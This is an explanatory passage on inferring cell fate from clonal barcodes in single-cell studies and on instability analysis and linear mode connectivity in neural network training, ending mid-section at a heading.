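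Jindal, Adil and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell lineage capture across genomic modalities with CellTag-multi*, tested whether chromatin contains some of the information missing from RNA. They used ATAC-seq, in which an enzyme attaches short tags to DNA wherever it is packed loosely enough for the enzyme to reach. Sequencing the tagged pieces shows which parts of the genome are open. A cell can generally use a gene more easily when the DNA that controls it is open.

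ATAC-seq reads pieces of the genome, not mRNA, so it normally misses a barcode that the cell has transcribed. Jindal and colleagues added a step that copies the barcode's mRNA into DNA inside the intact nucleus, and they surrounded the barcode with short sequences that the ATAC-seq chemistry recognizes. Together these changes increased barcode capture more than 200-fold. Adding a primer that amplifies the barcode much faster than the genome fragments raised the total gain to more than 50,000-fold. Each cell still goes through either ATAC-seq or RNA sequencing, but its barcode now links it to sisters that went through the other.

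They applied the method to cultures of immature blood cells from mouse bone marrow, the same kind that Weinreb and colleagues had used. After two and a half days they took half of the cells, measuring RNA in 5,161 and chromatin in 4,628, and let the rest grow until day 5. Of the 2,227 clones with both early and late members, 877 included cells from both kinds of measurement. They defined each clone's fate as the most common cell type among its day-5 members, then trained models to predict that fate from the early cells.

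| What the model used from the day-2.5 cells | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RNA from the genes for transcription factors | 63.8% |
| Chromatin at the binding sites of transcription factors | 72.7% |
| RNA from the 3,000 most variable genes | 75.6% |
| RNA and chromatin, from two sisters | 86.5% |

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and turn genes up or down. The openness of their binding sites predicted fate better than the RNA counts of the genes that encode them. Jindal and colleagues suggest that sequencing may have missed some of this RNA, or that the sites open before the cell makes much more of the factor, or both.

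Adding chromatin data to RNA data cut the error rate from 24.4% to 13.5%. Jindal and colleagues conclude that the two measurements contain complementary information. A control model that paired RNA and chromatin data from unrelated cells did worse, so the improvement depends on pairing data from cells of the same clone.

Chromatin could contribute less than the 11-point rise suggests, because the control does not remove every difference between the models. The combined model paired each RNA cell with a randomly chosen chromatin cell from the same clone, so it used data from two sisters, while the RNA model used data from one. A second sister could reduce noise even if it supplied only more RNA data. A stricter test would compare the combined model with one that uses RNA from two sisters. The combined model was also limited to clones with cells in both measurements. These clones are probably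 larger than average and may be easier to predict.

The 75.6% accuracy that Jindal and colleagues achieved with RNA alone does not contradict Weinreb and colleagues' 60%, because the two experiments used different sampling days and prediction models. Accuracy also depends on how common each fate is. If 70% of clones became monocytes, a model that always guessed monocyte would be right 70% of the time.

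The chromatin results also suggest how a fate bias could exist before RNA measurements can detect it. Open sites far from genes, and those inside the non-coding stretches of genes, predicted fate about as well as all open sites together, while sites at the starts of genes predicted it significantly less well. Many distant sites are enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of a gene elsewhere on the chromosome. An enhancer may open before its gene becomes more active, in which case ATAC-seq would detect the change before RNA sequencing could.

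Jindal and colleagues converted mouse fibroblasts into endoderm precursors, the same process in which Biddy and colleagues had earlier traced successful clones. They sampled two-thirds of the cells on day 3 and the rest on days 12 and 21. Some clones converted, while others ended in an off-target state. On day 3, an enhancer linked to the gene *Vegfd* was already more open in cells bound for the off-target state, but the gene's RNA did not differ until day 12.

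Jindal and colleagues also identified eight transcription factors whose binding sites were more open in off-target clones on day 3 but whose RNA showed no such bias. An experiment with one of them, Zfp281, confirmed that it pushes cells towards the off-target fate. This is stronger evidence than a gain in prediction accuracy, since a model can predict fate from a property that accompanies it without causing it. The experiment does not rule out that the RNA looked uninformative because of noise, and the researchers say that sequencing may have missed RNA from these genes. Off-target cells had also made less of the two proteins used to start the conversion. This simpler cause, which the RNA did show, accounts for some of the difference between the clones.

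### Methylation as a record of ancestry

A hidden variable can make separated sister cells adopt the same fate only if it lasts through several cell divisions. DNA methylation, a pattern of small chemical groups attached to the DNA, can last that long because cells can copy it when they divide.

*A mouse model with high clonal barcode diversity* (Li, Bowling and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARLIN, a mouse whose cells acquire edited barcodes when researchers switch on Cas9. The same team developed Camellia-seq, which measures RNA, methylation, open chromatin and the barcode in a single cell, according to the review *Cell Fate Determination and Lineage Tracing*. Researchers therefore don't need to combine measurements from different sister cells. The team found strong clonal memory in methylation, meaning that cells of one clone resembled each other more clearly in methylation than in RNA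 or open chromatin.

Clonal memory of a feature does not show that the feature influences fate. Methylation might record ancestry, as a barcode does, without affecting what the cell becomes. The weak clonal memory of open chromatin is also compatible with the gain that Jindal and colleagues measured. They compared sister cells within a few days in culture, whereas Li and colleagues worked with cells from mice. Open chromatin might influence a decision over several days and then change, leaving no lasting mark on the clone.

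### Fate bias in human B cells

Researchers cannot add barcodes to cells inside a person, but some human cells have natural ones. Each B cell, a white blood cell that can develop into an antibody-producing cell, rearranges the genes for its antibody receptor and passes the rearranged genes to its descendants. Swift, Horns and Quake (2023), in *Lineage tracing reveals fate bias and transcriptional memory in human B cells*, used these receptor sequences to identify clones. They took B cells from blood, stimulated them with the same mixture of signalling molecules, and sequenced samples on days 4, 8 and 12.

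Of 11,333 differentiating cells, 1,911 had at least one detected relative. Clones were twice as likely to contain a single fate as expected by chance, and only about 5% contained more than two. Swift and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling clone labels only among cells with similar numbers of mutations in the receptor gene. Those mutations distinguish B cells that have encountered an infection before from those that have not, so the fate bias is not just a difference between these two groups.

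It is less clear when the bias arose in Swift and colleagues' experiment than in Weinreb and colleagues'. Weinreb and colleagues separated sisters on day 2, so whatever made their fates match must have been present by then. Swift and colleagues did not separate relatives at the start of the culture, so a clone could have a single fate even if its founder was uncommitted. For example, a B cell might commit to a fate on day 5, divide twice and leave four relatives with that fate on day 8. Only 73 clones had members both before stimulation and later, too few to map early states to fates in detail.

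The bias may also be visible in RNA. Swift and colleagues found 6,937 genes whose activity varied less within clones than between them, so RNA patterns also persist within clones. The genes with the strongest effect overlapped heavily with those that distinguish cell types. The experiment is good evidence of an inherited fate bias, but it does not test whether RNA measurements miss that bias.

### Cancer clones split before drug treatment

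A drug that kills nearly all the cancer cells in a dish may leave a few that survive and multiply. These cells may have survived by chance after the drug was added, or they may have differed from the other cells beforehand. Researchers can test this by barcoding the cells, letting each clone grow, dividing the population among several dishes and treating them all identically. The same barcodes should recur across dishes if the clones already differed, whereas different barcodes should survive in each dish if survival was due to chance.

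Schaff, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-existing cell states predict resistance to multiple treatments*, ran this experiment on melanoma, a skin cancer. They let 350,000 barcoded cells double about six times, then divided them among twelve dishes, with an average of five or six cells per clone in each. They gave each of six treatments to two dishes: two targeted cancer drugs, two chemotherapy drugs, acidic medium, and a chemical that mimics a lack of oxygen. For every treatment, the clones that did best in one dish also tended to do best in the other.

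Clone size could produce the same agreement, since a clone that starts with more cells is more likely to leave survivors in both dishes. In a second experiment, Schaff and colleagues compared each clone's size before and after treatment. The correlations were only 0.11 for dabrafenib and 0.07 for trametinib, the two targeted drugs, so size explains little in those cases. The correlation for acidic medium was 0.71, so some of the agreement between the acid replicates may reflect initial clone size.

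The second experiment also included RNA sequencing of some cells before treatment. High activity of the gene *CD44* predicted resistance to several treatments, and further experiments confirmed it as a marker for three of the six. The early state was therefore at least partly detectable in RNA. The clones had a lasting bias, as in the blood experiments, but these results don't imply that RNA measurements would miss it.

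Clones can differ in the kind of resistance they develop as well as in whether they survive. *Diverse clonal fates emerge upon drug treatment of homogeneous cancer cells* (Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced FateMap, which combines barcodes with single-cell RNA sequencing to follow resistant clones. Even populations grown from a single cancer cell produced several types of resistant cell, and differences that existed before treatment largely determined which type a clone became. This held across several cell lines and drugs.

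Cells with a lasting bias can still have different outcomes under different treatments. In *AP-1 mediates cellular adaptation and memory formation*, researchers divided barcoded sister cells among three drug schedules: a high dose, a low dose, and a low dose followed by a high one. Some clones survived the low-then-high schedule but not the immediate high dose. Sisters of these survivors were also likely to survive the constant low dose. A cell's clone influenced its survival under each schedule, but the cells that survived the low-then-high schedule had adapted during treatment.

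Replicate dishes can also contain both resistance that predates treatment and resistance that develops during it. In *Lineage-coupled clonal capture identifies clonal evolution mechanisms and vulnerabilities*, researchers divided barcoded melanoma cells among five dishes treated with vemurafenib and an untreated control dish. After 40 days, some barcodes had become more common in several treated dishes, which suggests that the resistance was already present. The researchers attribute other cases to resistance that emerged later. A barcode that becomes more common in only one dish is ambiguous, because a clone with a modest advantage may by chance succeed in one dish and fail in the rest.

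All these experiments took place outside the body. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals influence of microenvironment on intrinsic fates* also states that sister cancer cells typically share a fate when researchers give them the same treatment separately. In a living animal, neighbouring tissue and the immune system can also affect the outcome, and how much the cell and its surroundings each contribute remains largely unknown.

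Barcodes can also mislead about when a cell's survival is determined if cells move in and out of a drug-tolerant state. *Inheritable cell-states shape drug-persister correlations and population dynamics in cancer cells* discusses an earlier experiment in which colorectal cancer cells kept all their barcode diversity after cisplatin treatment, leading the researchers to conclude that the survivors had probably acquired tolerance after the drug arrived. But if one cell in ten is tolerant at any moment and cells switch state roughly once per division, a clone of 64 cells would contain no tolerant cell only about 0.1% of the time. Nearly every barcode would survive, even though each cell's state when the drug arrived determined whether it lived. If cells instead passed their state unchanged to all their descendants, nine barcodes in ten would disappear.

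Rapid switching also affects comparisons between sisters. If a state rarely lasts longer than one division, sisters separated several divisions before treatment will often have different fates, even though each cell's fate was already set when treatment began.

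## How trajectory inference scores against clonal data

Clonal data can be used to grade trajectory inference because they show what an early cell's relatives became. Weinreb and colleagues used their LARRY cultures to test three programs on the choice between neutrophil and monocyte fates. For each cell sequenced on day 2, the programs had to predict from RNA alone the fraction of its relatives that became neutrophils rather than monocytes.

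Population balance analysis assumes a fixed landscape and no hidden variables. Waddington-OT, an optimal-transport method that allows for cell division and death, assumes that a cell's most likely descendants are the later cells closest to it in RNA counts.

FateID trains a classifier on cells of known mature type, applies it to slightly less mature cells, and works backwards in this way to the most immature ones. The method relies on immature cells already showing faint traces of the gene expression of their future type.

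All three programs did poorly on early progenitors, the least mature of the day-2 cells. Their predictions had correlations below 0.26 with the clonal outcomes, accounting for less than 7% of the variation (0.26²). Predictions based on held-out clones reached a correlation of 0.5, or 25% of the variation. Predictions from just ten genes, which Weinreb and colleagues had selected with the help of clonal data, were also better than those of the three programs.

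### Why a perfect method would not score 1

The target is itself a noisy measurement. Suppose each relative of a cell independently becomes a neutrophil with probability *p*, and sequencing finds *k* of these relatives. The observed fraction *F* varies partly because *p* differs between cells and partly by chance. A method that knew every cell's *p* exactly would score

$$\mathrm{corr}(p, F) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/k}}$$

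If half of the cells have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.3, this perfect method scores 0.61 with one relative per cell and 0.87 with five. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.20 and 0.42 respectively. Low correlations are therefore expected among cells with only a slight bias, which probably include many early progenitors.

The held-out clones provide a more realistic standard than a score of 1. A clone can help predict an unrelated cell's fate only if the two had similar RNA counts early on, so the score of 0.5 shows how well a method can predict fate from RNA data when it is given the fates of similar cells. More clones or a better measure of similarity could raise this practical ceiling.

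### What the RNA map gets right

In the same experiment, Weinreb and colleagues also found that clones progressed steadily along pseudotime from one sample to the next. Because barcodes identify actual relatives, this is good evidence that the inferred order is right for these cells. *Comprehensive RNA velocity by modeling the cascade of gene regulation* reports that its velocity method, TSvelo, also recovers the order from undifferentiated to mature cells in 49,302 cells from the experiment's LARRY data.

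Weinreb and colleagues also compared two measures of how closely the mature cell types are related. The clonal measure treats two types as close if they share barcodes more often than expected by chance. The other uses only the distance between the types on the RNA map. In culture the results correlated at 0.93, so the RNA map alone would have given nearly the same hierarchy. After transplantation into mice the correlation was 0.58, so the RNA map explained about a third of the variation in the clonal hierarchy.

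A program can draw the right hierarchy and still predict individual fates badly, because the hierarchy depends on averages over many cells. A map can correctly show that neutrophils and monocytes share early states without showing which cells in those states will become neutrophils and which will become monocytes. The map may be enough for someone who wants to know which cell types a tissue produces and through which intermediate states.

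The monocytes in this experiment show that a map can be incomplete even at the level of cell types. Some clones produced monocytes and neutrophils, and others produced monocytes and dendritic cells, which alert other immune cells to microbes. Both routes lead to monocytes similar enough to count as one type. Weinreb and colleagues found that mature monocytes kept traces of their route in their gene expression, but without clonal data, an analyst could not tell whether this variation reflected ancestry or something more recent, such as exposure to different signals. A method that draws a tree with a single origin for each cell type would also miss one of the routes.

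### How CoSpar combines barcodes with RNA

Barcodes can be part of the calculation as well as a check on it. Wang and Klein's program CoSpar uses them to compute a transition map *T*, in which the entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of the progeny of a cell in state *i* that later occupy state *j*. If *P*ᵢ is the share of a clone's cells in state *i*, then each clone should satisfy

$$P_j(t_2) = \sum_i P_i(t_1)\,T_{ij}$$

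With enough clones, one could solve these equations for *T* directly. Real experiments have far fewer clones than cell states, so many maps fit the data. CoSpar selects among them by assuming that the map is sparse, meaning that a cell can reach only a few of the later states, and coherent, meaning that cells in similar states have similar fates.

The program starts with the usual graph of cells linked by similar RNA counts and a map that allows transitions only between early and late cells of the same clone. Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger explain that it then alternates between smoothing, which spreads each cell's transitions to its neighbours on the graph, and thresholding, which deletes the weak transitions. It repeats these steps, keeping to transitions within clones, until the map stops changing.

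Suppose a clone has two early cells, *a* and *b*, and its late cells are half neutrophils and half monocytes. The barcode alone does not show which early cell corresponds to which fate, but other clones can resolve the ambiguity. If other clones with early cells like *a* produced only neutrophils, smoothing strengthens the transition from *a* to neutrophils, and thresholding removes the one from *a* to monocytes.

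CoSpar can also work with clones sampled only at the end of an experiment. It then estimates both the map and which early cells belonged to each clone. Without clonal data, it applies sparsity and coherence to the RNA data alone.

Wang and Klein tested all these versions on the LARRY data by predicting each early cell's bias towards neutrophils or monocytes. The initial maps, using RNA alone, scored between 0.51 and 0.54. CoSpar raised this to 0.69, close to the upper limit of 0.72 for this prediction. With clones from day 6 only, CoSpar scored 0.68. These scores are not comparable with the 0.26 from the earlier benchmark, which covered early progenitors and had a ceiling of 0.5.

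Barcodes made the result more reliable in this comparison but did not improve the best score. The RNA-only score depended heavily on how the analyst measured the distance between cells, while the score with clones barely did. When Wang and Klein repeated the test on fibroblasts converting into endoderm precursors, a different distance measure worked best. Without clonal data, an analyst would not have known which measure to choose for either tissue.

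The clones also helped with finer distinctions, such as between two kinds of progenitor in culture. One gives rise to red cells and platelet-producing cells, and the other to three rarer types, including mast cells. The method from the original LARRY study found very few genes that distinguished the two progenitors, while CoSpar found 377, some already known to play a role in these fates and others only candidates. When Wang and Klein discarded more than 90% of the clones in the fibroblast data, keeping those with the weakest bias, CoSpar still recovered 73 of the 100 marker genes found with the full data.

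### Two other ways to use clones

LineageOT adds a family tree to optimal transport. It uses the tree to estimate the RNA state of each late cell's ancestor at the earlier time, then matches these estimates to the cells measured at that time. It would estimate different ancestors for two monocytes with similar RNA counts if one's close relatives were neutrophils and the other's were dendritic cells. The method works best with edited barcodes, because static ones do not record the order in which cells separated.

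*Deciphering Cell Fate and Clonal Dynamics via Integrative Single-Cell Lineage Modeling* (Fu, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) introduced Clonotrace, which compares whole clones instead of individual cells. It describes each clone by how its cells are spread over the RNA map, smoothing the result because most clones have few sequenced cells. It then uses optimal transport to measure how much each pair of clones differs, and groups clones with similar distributions into profiles. Two immature cells may have nearly the same RNA counts but belong to different profiles, for example because one cell's clone produces only monocytes and the other's also produces neutrophils.

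Fu and colleagues tested this distinction by adding simulated clones to RNA data from the LARRY study. Clonotrace's estimate of a cell's chance of belonging to a two-fate clone had a correlation of 0.89 with the true value, compared with 0.79 for one-fate clones. It also recovered 63% of the genes associated with the difference, and 11% of the genes it reported were wrong. In a harder simulation based on T cells from brain tumours, it found only 183 of 776 such genes. Because Fu and colleagues constructed the clones themselves, these scores show that the program can recover the kind of pattern it was designed for, but not how well it predicts the fates of real blood cells.

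### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The LARRY data have become a common test for new methods, but the tests differ in difficulty. *FIERCE*, which infers trajectories from RNA, uses only clones that produced a single mature type or stayed immature. This excludes mixed clones, whose early cells are the hardest to assign. *MultistageOT* (2025) compares each day-2 cell's most probable predicted fate with the fates of its sister cells. This score treats a predicted 55% chance of becoming a neutrophil the same as a 95% chance.

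Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *LIFT* on the choice between neutrophils and monocytes, from day 2 to day 6. They trained some of the methods twice, once pairing early cells with late cells that were close on the RNA map and once pairing them by barcode. They used the cells of 20% of the barcodes as the test set.

| Method | Basis for pairing early and late cells | Distance from the real day-6 population | Mean error in fate probability | Correlation with clonal fate |
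|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | RNA | 0.301 | 0.336 | 0.657 |
| Flow matching | Barcodes | 0.539 | 0.366 | 0.728 |
| Mean Flow | RNA | 0.370 | 0.343 | 0.643 |
| Mean Flow | Barcodes | 0.549 | 0.349 | 0.689 |
| Score matching | RNA | 0.190 | 0.296 | 0.735 |
| LIFT | RNA | 0.247 | 0.223 | 0.705 |
| LIFT | Barcodes | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.803 |

The best correlation was 0.735 from RNA alone and 0.803 with barcodes. A method can evidently produce the right mix of late cells while connecting them to the wrong early ones. Score matching reproduced the day-6 population most accurately, but its fate probabilities were off by 0.296 on average. Barcodes nearly halved LIFT's error in fate probability but slightly worsened its match to the population.

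Barcodes did little or nothing to reduce the mean error of flow matching and Mean Flow because both methods map each early state to a single end state. If a cell has a 70% chance of becoming a monocyte, they can predict only 0% or 100%, so they are off by at least 30 percentage points. LIFT adds a random input and is run 1,000 times from each early state, so it can predict intermediate probabilities.

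These correlations are much higher than the 0.26 from 2020, but they do not show that prediction for early progenitors has improved that much. Yang and colleagues did not test early progenitors separately from day-2 cells that had visibly begun to mature, which are easier to predict. They also reduced each cell's RNA counts to two coordinates on a map. A method can score 0.8 from those two coordinates, which suggests that much of this task is recognizing where a cell lies on a broad path.

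Predictions from RNA also depend on the analyst's choices. Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment*, ran two RNA-only programs on LARRY cells with many settings and kept the settings that fitted the data about as well as the default. The predicted fate changed under at least one of these settings for 46% of cells with a random-walk program and 85% with Palantir, a widely used program of the same family. Two runs that differed only in random seed disagreed on about 12% of cells with the first program and 24% with Palantir.

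Fate predictions that stayed the same across all settings were more often right. For the random-walk program, they disagreed with the clonal outcome 11% of the time, compared with 28% for predictions that changed. The rates for Palantir were 19% and 31%. Predicting a late cell's type from the rest of its clone would have been wrong 12.5% of the time. But when Bhupatiraju used Palantir to separate monocytes from all other types, the stable predictions were wrong more often than the unstable ones (45% versus 27%), probably because all the settings merged the same two outcomes. The work is a single-author preprint from a high school in Texas, so these figures need independent confirmation.

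### Missing information and unused information

A program may predict fate badly because the RNA data lack the relevant information or because the program does not use it. Training on clonal data helps to separate these causes. If a trained program predicts the fates of new cells from RNA data alone better than an untrained one does, the RNA data must contain information that the untrained program did not use.

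By this test, the three programs in the 2020 benchmark left a good deal of the information in the RNA measurements unused. The ten selected genes and the held-out clones both gave better predictions from the same kind of measurements. LIFT's improvement from 0.705 to 0.803 has the same explanation, since the program used barcodes only during training and predicted from a cell's position on the RNA map alone.

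Programs can overlook such information partly because most of them compare cells across many genes at once. Suppose 1,000 genes vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and ten of them differ by 1 on average between future neutrophils and future monocytes. The squared distance between two cells averages 2,000 if they share a fate and 2,010 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 89. A cell's nearest neighbours are then almost as likely to have the other fate as the same one. But a score that adds up only the ten informative genes would classify 94% of cells correctly. Real genes don't vary independently, but the problem is similar if most of the variation between cells comes from something other than fate, such as their stage in the division cycle.

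Matching cells by the smallest change causes a different kind of error. Majima, Kojima and colleagues (2024) note in *LineageVAE* that optimal-transport methods such as Waddington-OT have difficulty when cells in similar states develop into several types. The nearest late cell may not be a descendant, and choosing better genes would not necessarily correct this. LIFT's two versions used the same map coordinates, so its gain came from better pairing.

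Showing that information is missing is harder. The gap between 0.5 and 1 in the early progenitors also reflects chance events after day 2, the small number of relatives per cell, and whatever a predictor could still learn from more clones. Predictions from a mature sister are more accurate, which is better evidence, although noisy RNA counts could explain that too. If predictions for new clones improve when the training set grows, the existing data contained unused information. If they improve only when biologists sequence more of each cell's RNA, the earlier measurements missed that information. If neither helps and sisters still predict better, the most likely explanation is a property of the cell that its RNA does not reflect.

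## Branching runs from one checkpoint to find when training becomes stable

Copies of a checkpoint are identical, unlike sister cells, so any difference between the finished networks must arise after the copying. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses a method called instability analysis, which compares such copies to find the point in training after which different training noise no longer leads them to different regions of weight space.

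### How instability analysis works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network for *k* steps from its random initial weights and save the checkpoint.
2. Copy the checkpoint and train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and augmentation.
3. Build a series of networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two finished networks.
4. Measure the error of each network on the line, and subtract the average error of the two ends from the highest error found.
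5. Repeat with checkpoints from other steps.

The researcher computes the networks on the line by averaging the weights of the two finished networks, with no further training. If a weight is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the network halfway between them.

Let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the weights of the two finished networks, and let *E*(*W*) be the share of images that a network with weights *W* classifies wrongly. The result of step 4 is the error barrier:

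$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \frac{E(W_1) + E(W_2)}{2}$$

If the barrier is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. The stability onset is the earliest checkpoint whose copies have this property after training.

Frankle and colleagues measured the error at 30 evenly spaced values of *α*. They used three initializations and three runs from each, and averaged the barrier over the nine combinations. They counted a network as stable if its average barrier was below 2 percentage points. This margin allows for noise and matches the rise in error on the curved low-error paths that earlier researchers found between trained networks.

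The following errors are invented, with five points on the line instead of 30:

| Copies made at | *α* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | *α* = 1 | Average of the ends | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 10% | 31% | 62% | 28% | 8% | 9% | 53 points |
| Step 5,000 | 9.2% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 8.8% | 9% | 0.8 points |

The two copies made at step 100 ended up with a large barrier between them, while the two made at step 5,000 did not, so the network counts as stable from step 5,000. Test scores would not show this difference, because all four finished networks are about equally good.

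The formula can also give a positive barrier when the error doesn't peak between the two ends. If the ends have errors of 6% and 12% and the error rises steadily between them, the highest error is 12%, which is 3 percentage points above the average of 9%. Some later researchers instead subtract the straight line between the two errors, which gives zero in this case. The two methods give similar results when the finished copies have nearly equal errors, as they usually do.

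### How an early disturbance can have a permanent effect

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why copies might separate early in training but not later. Its output is *abx* and the correct output is *x*, so training pushes *ab* toward 1. Both *a* = *b* = 1 and *a* = *b* = −1 are perfect solutions. Halfway between them, both weights are 0 and the model outputs 0 for every input, so a high error barrier separates the two solutions.

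With the loss (*ab* − 1)² and learning rate *η*, one step of gradient descent changes the sum of the weights as follows:

$$(a+b)_{\text{new}} = (a+b)\,\big[1 + 2\eta(1-ab)\big]$$

As long as *ab* is below 1, the sum moves away from zero. If a checkpoint has a sum of 0.001, a small random disturbance can reverse its sign, and two copies may end at opposite solutions. After the sum has grown to 1, a disturbance of the same size can't reverse its sign, so both copies end at the same solution.

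The two solutions also compute exactly the same function, so a barrier shows that two networks are separated in weight space but not that they behave differently. In larger networks, reordering the hidden units can create a barrier in the same way.

### When five image classifiers became stable

Frankle and colleagues tested networks on three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

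| Network | Images | Stability onset | Share of training completed | Test error at onset | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Initialization | 0% | Untrained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

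(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

Only LeNet was stable from initialization, with error rising by less than one percentage point along the line between its trained copies. For all the other networks, error along the line between copies trained from the same initial weights rose to the level of random guessing. The number of weights does not explain this difference, since LeNet has about 266,000 and ResNet-20 about 274,000. The two networks differ in design, training method and the difficulty of their images, and the experiment does not separate these factors.

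The two CIFAR-10 networks became stable early, ResNet-20 after about five epochs and VGG-16 after fewer than three. At that point both still made about three times as many errors as they would at the end, and their weights were closer to the initial values than to the final ones. Copies branched then stayed linearly connected despite the large changes still to come. Frankle and colleagues also compared copies of these two networks at every epoch and found that those connected at the end had generally been connected throughout.

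The ImageNet results depend on whether error is measured on test or training images. The onsets in the table come from test images. On training images, the barriers were slightly higher, so ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any checkpoint tested. For the three smaller networks, the onset was the same on both sets of images.

### Whether late copies simply had less time

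Copies made late in training have fewer steps to move apart. Two copies made after the last step are identical, so their barrier is zero whatever happened before. If the barrier shrinks as *k* increases, the cause might therefore be the shorter remaining training rather than a change in the network.

Frankle and colleagues checked this by giving every copy a full training run, no matter when it was made, and restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. Less remaining training time could hardly have explained the onset of stability in these networks anyway, since copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 still have about 61,000 of their 63,000 steps left.

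The researchers did not report this control for the ImageNet networks. Those copies had about 80% of training left at the onset of stability, so the shorter remaining training time is a less likely explanation than a change in the network, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

### Stability and pruned networks

Frankle and colleagues developed instability analysis partly to explain a puzzle about pruning, which means permanently removing some of a network's weights. Researchers can often remove 90% of the weights from a trained network without losing accuracy. But if they train such a small network from the start, it usually ends up less accurate than the full one.

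The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the full network's accuracy if trained alone. To look for one, researchers train the full network, remove the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step *k*, and train again. Resetting to initialization (*k* = 0) had worked on small problems but not on harder ones.

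The heavily pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. When ResNet-20 was pruned to 16.8% of its weights and those weights were reset to their initial values, it was unstable and its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below the full network's. The subnetwork became stable when the researchers instead reset its weights to their values from step 500, and it reached full accuracy at about the same point. Subnetworks of ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 5, compared with epoch 18 for the full network.

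Lowering the learning rate made the subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 stable when trained from initialization, and as accurate as the full networks. This supports the link between stability and accuracy. However, the lower rate also reduced the full ResNet-20's accuracy from 91.7% to 88.8%, so its subnetwork had a lower accuracy to match.

Stability alone was not enough for full accuracy. When fewer than 13.4% of ResNet-20's weights remained, none of the reset points the researchers tried restored full accuracy, although the error still fell when the subnetworks became stable. When more than 80% of the weights remained, stability and accuracy were not linked in this way, and even a random choice of weights reached full accuracy.

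### The link to linearized training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, ran similar experiments to find out what else changes in a network around the stability onset. They call the original network the parent and its copies the children. The barrier between children fell close to zero for those spawned after two to five epochs, in ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. It fell equally fast with a constant learning rate, so the usual late reductions in learning rate don't explain the result. Several other network designs behaved similarly.

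They compared the onset with changes in how the network responds to its weights. For small changes in the weights, a network's output on an image *x* changes almost in proportion:

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + J(x)\,(w - w_0)$$

Here *w*₀ is the list of weights at a checkpoint, and *J*(*x*) gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. In ordinary training, *J* changes as the weights do. In linearized training, the researcher computes *J* once, at the checkpoint, and then trains the formula on the right-hand side. The model can then recombine the features the network had at the checkpoint, but it can't develop new ones.

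To track how *J* changes, Fort and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel:

$$\kappa(x, x') = J(x)\,J(x')^{\mathsf T}$$

The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one image *x′* affects the output for another image *x*. It changed quickly during the first few epochs, then slowed to a steady rate at about the time the barrier disappeared.

The features from those first epochs were already useful. Linearized training from the random initial weights gave poor results, but starting it after three or four epochs of ordinary training reduced the error at least threefold. Starting it after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training.

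Linearized training helps explain why late children might be linearly connected. The usual classification loss is convex in the network's outputs. If the outputs are also linear in the weights, the loss at any point on the straight line between two children is at most the corresponding weighted average of their losses, so there is no loss barrier. Children that stay where the linear approximation around their parent is accurate will therefore be connected.

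A further experiment by Fort and colleagues supports this explanation. They compared linearized training with ordinary training at a very low learning rate. Ordinary training did better only if the comparison began in the first few epochs, and its advantage disappeared when the barrier did.

At normal learning rates, however, the linear approximation is too inaccurate to be the whole explanation. Linearized training did not match ordinary training until 30 to 90 epochs had passed, long after the barrier had disappeared, so the network continues to develop useful features after runs branched from it have become linearly connected. The barrier, the speed at which the kernel changes and the advantage of ordinary over linearized training all fall at about the same time, but this does not establish that any one of them causes the others.

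### Easy images become stable before hard ones

The barrier measured over a whole collection of images is an average, and training may become stable at different times for different groups of images. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, tested this by scoring the difficulty of each training image. The score is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the right answer early in training, averaged over several runs. It is 0 if the network gives all the probability to the right class and about 1.4 if it gives all the probability to a wrong one.

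They then measured the barrier separately on the 1,000 images with the lowest scores, the 1,000 with the highest, and a random selection, using the same networks on the line each time. The barrier on the easy images fell close to zero at very early spawning times, while the barrier on the hard images was still high at much later ones.

A network can therefore pass the usual stability test while remaining unstable on hard images. For example, if the barrier were 50 percentage points on 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and zero on the rest, the barrier for the whole set would be 1 point, below the 2-point threshold.

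This does not necessarily mean that training settles the answers to hard images later. Averaging the weights of two networks may slightly weaken the resulting network, which would probably fail on hard images first. It could still classify easy images correctly even if averaging had affected them just as much. Some of the hard images are also unusual. Paul and colleagues found that images with the very highest scores often had wrong labels, odd angles or uncommon backgrounds.

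### One region, many finished networks

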